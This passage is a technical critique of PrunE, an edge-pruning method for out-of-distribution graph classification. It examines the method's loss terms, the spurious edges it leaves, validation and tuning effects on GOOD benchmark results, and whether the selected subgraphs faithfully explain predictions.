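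Their explanation is that selectors treat spurious edges as causal when both kinds are strongly correlated with the label. This does not fit the dataset, because the base is independent of the label in the covariate split. A simpler explanation is that part of a motif is often enough to identify it. If four edges distinguish a house from a cycle and a crane, keeping the other two does not lower the classification loss during training, even though the classifier might need them when the base is unfamiliar.

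PrunE tries to discard uninformative edges and relies on the classification loss to retain the motif. Yao and colleagues base this on earlier findings that networks trained with ERM learn causal features well even when their predictions rely heavily on spurious ones. A selector network gives each edge a probability p of being kept, and training minimises

CE + λ₁·(kept share − η)² + λ₂·(average of |p − 1/m| over the lowest-scoring K% of edges)

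where CE is the classification loss, m is the number of edges in the graph, and η is the share of edges to keep, chosen from 0.5, 0.75 and 0.85. The second term is the size constraint. The third, the alignment term, pushes the weakest edges towards a probability close to zero.

For the 13-edge graph with η = 0.75, λ₁ = 10 and λ₂ = 0.01, keeping every edge gives a size penalty of 10 × 0.25², or 0.625. If the lowest-scoring edges all have p = 0.3, the alignment term adds 0.01 × (0.3 − 0.077), or about 0.002. The alignment term has to be weak because K may be large enough to include motif edges, and the classification loss must be able to raise p for those edges again.

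PrunE had the best average in eight of the nine settings in the main comparison. It scored 91.5% on the base split of Motif, close to the 92.6% that ERM reached on familiar data, and 90.3% on the concept version, nine points above ERM. Training on Motif took 502 seconds for PrunE, compared with 494 for ERM and 1,729 for CIGA.

Several details make these gains harder to interpret:

- PrunE used a four-layer network that sums over nodes on Motif. GOOD's ERM scores come from a three-layer network that averages over them, so part of the gain may come from the architecture.
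- The main table leaves out LIRS, which Yao and colleagues discuss in an appendix. LIRS scored 74.5% on the size split, eight points above PrunE, and was also slightly ahead on both HIV splits.
- The paper marks PrunE's lead over AIA on HIV scaffolds (71.84 ± 0.61 against 71.15 ± 1.81) as statistically significant, which is implausible with four runs of PrunE.

Yao and colleagues isolated part of the method in one experiment by setting the target of the alignment term to 0.5 instead of 1/m. Accuracy on the base split fell to 74.5%, with a spread of 20 points. The low target clearly matters, although a target of 0.5 may itself do harm by keeping uninformative edges in the graph.

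### Spurious edges that PrunE leaves

The size constraint penalises keeping too few edges as well as too many. If PrunE kept only the six edges of the house, the kept share would be 0.46 and the penalty would be 10 × 0.29², or 0.83, which is more than the 0.625 for keeping the entire graph. The penalty is lowest at about ten edges, so at least four edges from outside the house remain. The theorem that PrunE recovers only the invariant subgraph does not account for this conflict, because it assumes the alignment term has already reduced every spurious edge's probability to 1/m.

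Yao and colleagues report how many of the lowest-scoring edges lie outside the motif. From their averages for the lower half of the edges, we can estimate what the upper half contains:

| | Motif, base | Motif, size |
|---|---|---|
| Edges outside the motif, as a share of all edges | 61% | 94% |
| Motif edges that rank in the upper half | 87% | 87% |
| Edges outside the motif, as a share of the upper half | 32% | 89% |

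Recall is good in both cases, but on the size split nearly 90% of the higher-ranked edges are still spurious. Yao and colleagues stress that over 90% of the lowest-scoring edges are spurious, but on the size split random selection would do about as well, since 94% of all edges are spurious.

The classification loss also protects any spurious edge that predicts the label. In the two-feature example, if the budget leaves room for only one of the two pieces, the selector keeps the spurious piece because it predicts the label better. If there is room for both, the selector keeps both and the predicted label follows the spurious one. The proof that pruning preserves the causal subgraph requires that subgraph to be more informative about the label than the spurious one, which its stated assumption does not guarantee. PrunE therefore needs a strong invariant signal, as CIGA does. Yao and colleagues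 acknowledge that spurious edges strongly correlated with the label may survive, and those are the edges that form a shortcut.

### Validation data and the tuning budget

GOOD reports every OOD result twice, once with the training checkpoint that did best on familiar validation data and once with the one that did best on shifted validation data. The choice can reverse a comparison. These are ROC-AUC scores in per cent on HIV molecules split by size:

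| Shift | Validation data | ERM | V-REx | DIR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Covariate | Familiar | 58.4 | 60.2 | 56.9 |
| Covariate | Shifted | 59.9 | 58.5 | 57.1 |
| Concept | Familiar | 44.8 | 44.4 | 68.3 |
| Concept | Shifted | 63.3 | 60.2 | 72.6 |

Under covariate shift, V-REx beats ERM by 1.8 points with familiar validation data and loses by 1.4 with shifted data. Both differences are within the noise, but a paper that reported only the first could present it as a gain. Under concept shift, DIR's lead over ERM shrinks from 23.6 points to 9.4. Choosing a better checkpoint improves ERM by 18.5 points without changing its objective.

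Gui and colleagues recommend validating on data with the kinds of shift expected in the test data. This is sensible if such data exist. But, as with GALA, the data amount to an extra environment, which a practitioner could also train on.

The number of settings that a researcher tries also matters. *In Search of Lost Domain Generalization* (Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz, 2020) showed for images that carefully tuned ERM could match methods designed for OOD generalisation. ERM has no method-specific setting to tune. For graphs, the search ranges that Yao and colleagues list give 4 settings for IRM, 25 for CIGA, 35 for AIA and, if every combination counts, 216 for PrunE. They nevertheless criticise LIRS for needing nearly 100 combinations.

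Searching over many settings can produce a gain by luck alone. Suppose a method's settings all perform equally well on average, but on any one benchmark their validation and test scores each have a standard deviation of three points, with a correlation of 0.5 between them. Picking the setting with the best validation score then raises the expected test score by 1.3 points with 3 settings, 2.9 with 25 and 4.2 with 216. Many of the reported gains on molecules are smaller than that. Luck of this size could not produce PrunE's 23-point lead over ERM on the base split of Motif.

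### Whether a selected subgraph explains the prediction

Yao and colleagues present PrunE's subgraphs as explanations of its predictions. An explanation is correct if it contains the true cause of the label, and faithful if the prediction depends on it. When a classifier relies on the hexagon, the explanation is faithful if the selector highlights the hexagon and unfaithful if the selector highlights the house.

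Edge recall and precision measure whether the extracted subgraph is correct. PrunE's selector generally ranks motif edges above base edges, but Yao and colleagues calculated its edge-ranking score using only graphs that the model classified correctly. This excluded the misclassified graphs, where a shortcut would be most likely to show. High accuracy does not guarantee a correct subgraph. IDG, the norm-based method of Qiu and colleagues, clearly beat ERM when the base shifted, although its extractor kept only 44% of the motif's edges.

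A subgraph can have perfect precision and still be unfaithful, because the selector takes the whole graph as input. For example, a selector could keep five motif edges if it detects a hexagon and four if it does not, and a classifier could predict "house" whenever it receives five edges. Every selected edge would be causal, but the prediction would depend entirely on the hexagon. CIGA's default setting leaks information in a more ordinary way, through the node vectors it passes to the classifier.

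To test faithfulness, one can replace the hexagon with a ladder, run the selector again and check whether the prediction changes. Holding the selected subgraph fixed would miss the leak, because the information is carried by the change in the selector's choice. A second test is to change the house and leave the hexagon alone, which should change the prediction. These tests work best on artificial graphs, because replacing part of a molecule in the same way may produce one that cannot exist.

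### Graphs whose nodes carry text

GOOD-SST2 consists of sentence graphs for sentiment classification, like Graph-SST5, but sentence length defines the shift. In the covariate version, according to *Score-based Conditional Out-of-Distribution Augmentation for Graph Covariate Shift* (2024), the training graphs have 1 to 7 nodes and the test graphs 15 to 56. In the concept version, length predicts the sentiment in training and the association is reversed in the test data, so length is a genuine shortcut. Accuracies with shifted validation data were:

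| Method | Covariate | Concept |
|---|---|---|
| ERM | 81.3% | 72.4% |
| IRM | 79.9% | 77.5% |
| V-REx | 80.6% | 73.2% |
| DIR | 77.7% | 68.8% |

IRM gained five points under concept shift, where there is an unstable relation to remove. This is one of its three wins in GOOD. It gave no benefit in the covariate version, where length is not supposed to predict the label. DIR, which selects a subgraph, did worse than ERM in both versions, possibly because length is a property of the whole sentence and no particular set of edges contains it.

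On Twitter sentences, Yao and colleagues measured 63.4% for PrunE, 62.3% for CIGA, 60.5% for ERM and 48.6% for DisC. CIGA also scored higher than ERM in the original CIGA experiments. However, the data has no known shortcut, so we again cannot tell from the scores whether a method removed one.

In other networks, each node is a whole document. GOOD-WebKB classifies university web pages into five types, using the words on each page and the links between pages. The training and test pages come from different universities. ERM scored 14.3% and the best method 24.6%, while random guessing would score 20%. There are only 244 training pages and 126 test pages, so these results are weak evidence about any method. On Cora, a much larger citation network, GOOD splits papers by how many of the selected words they contain. ERM scored 64.9% and the best method 65.2%.

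None of these datasets marks which words are spurious, so they only allow a comparison of overall accuracy. A more direct test would edit a suspect phrase in one document, such as a university's name, and count how many predictions change across the network. The tester would have to recompute the vectors of every node that message passing can reach from the edited page. Deleting the phrase from one page could leave that page's prediction unchanged because linked pages from the same university still contain it.
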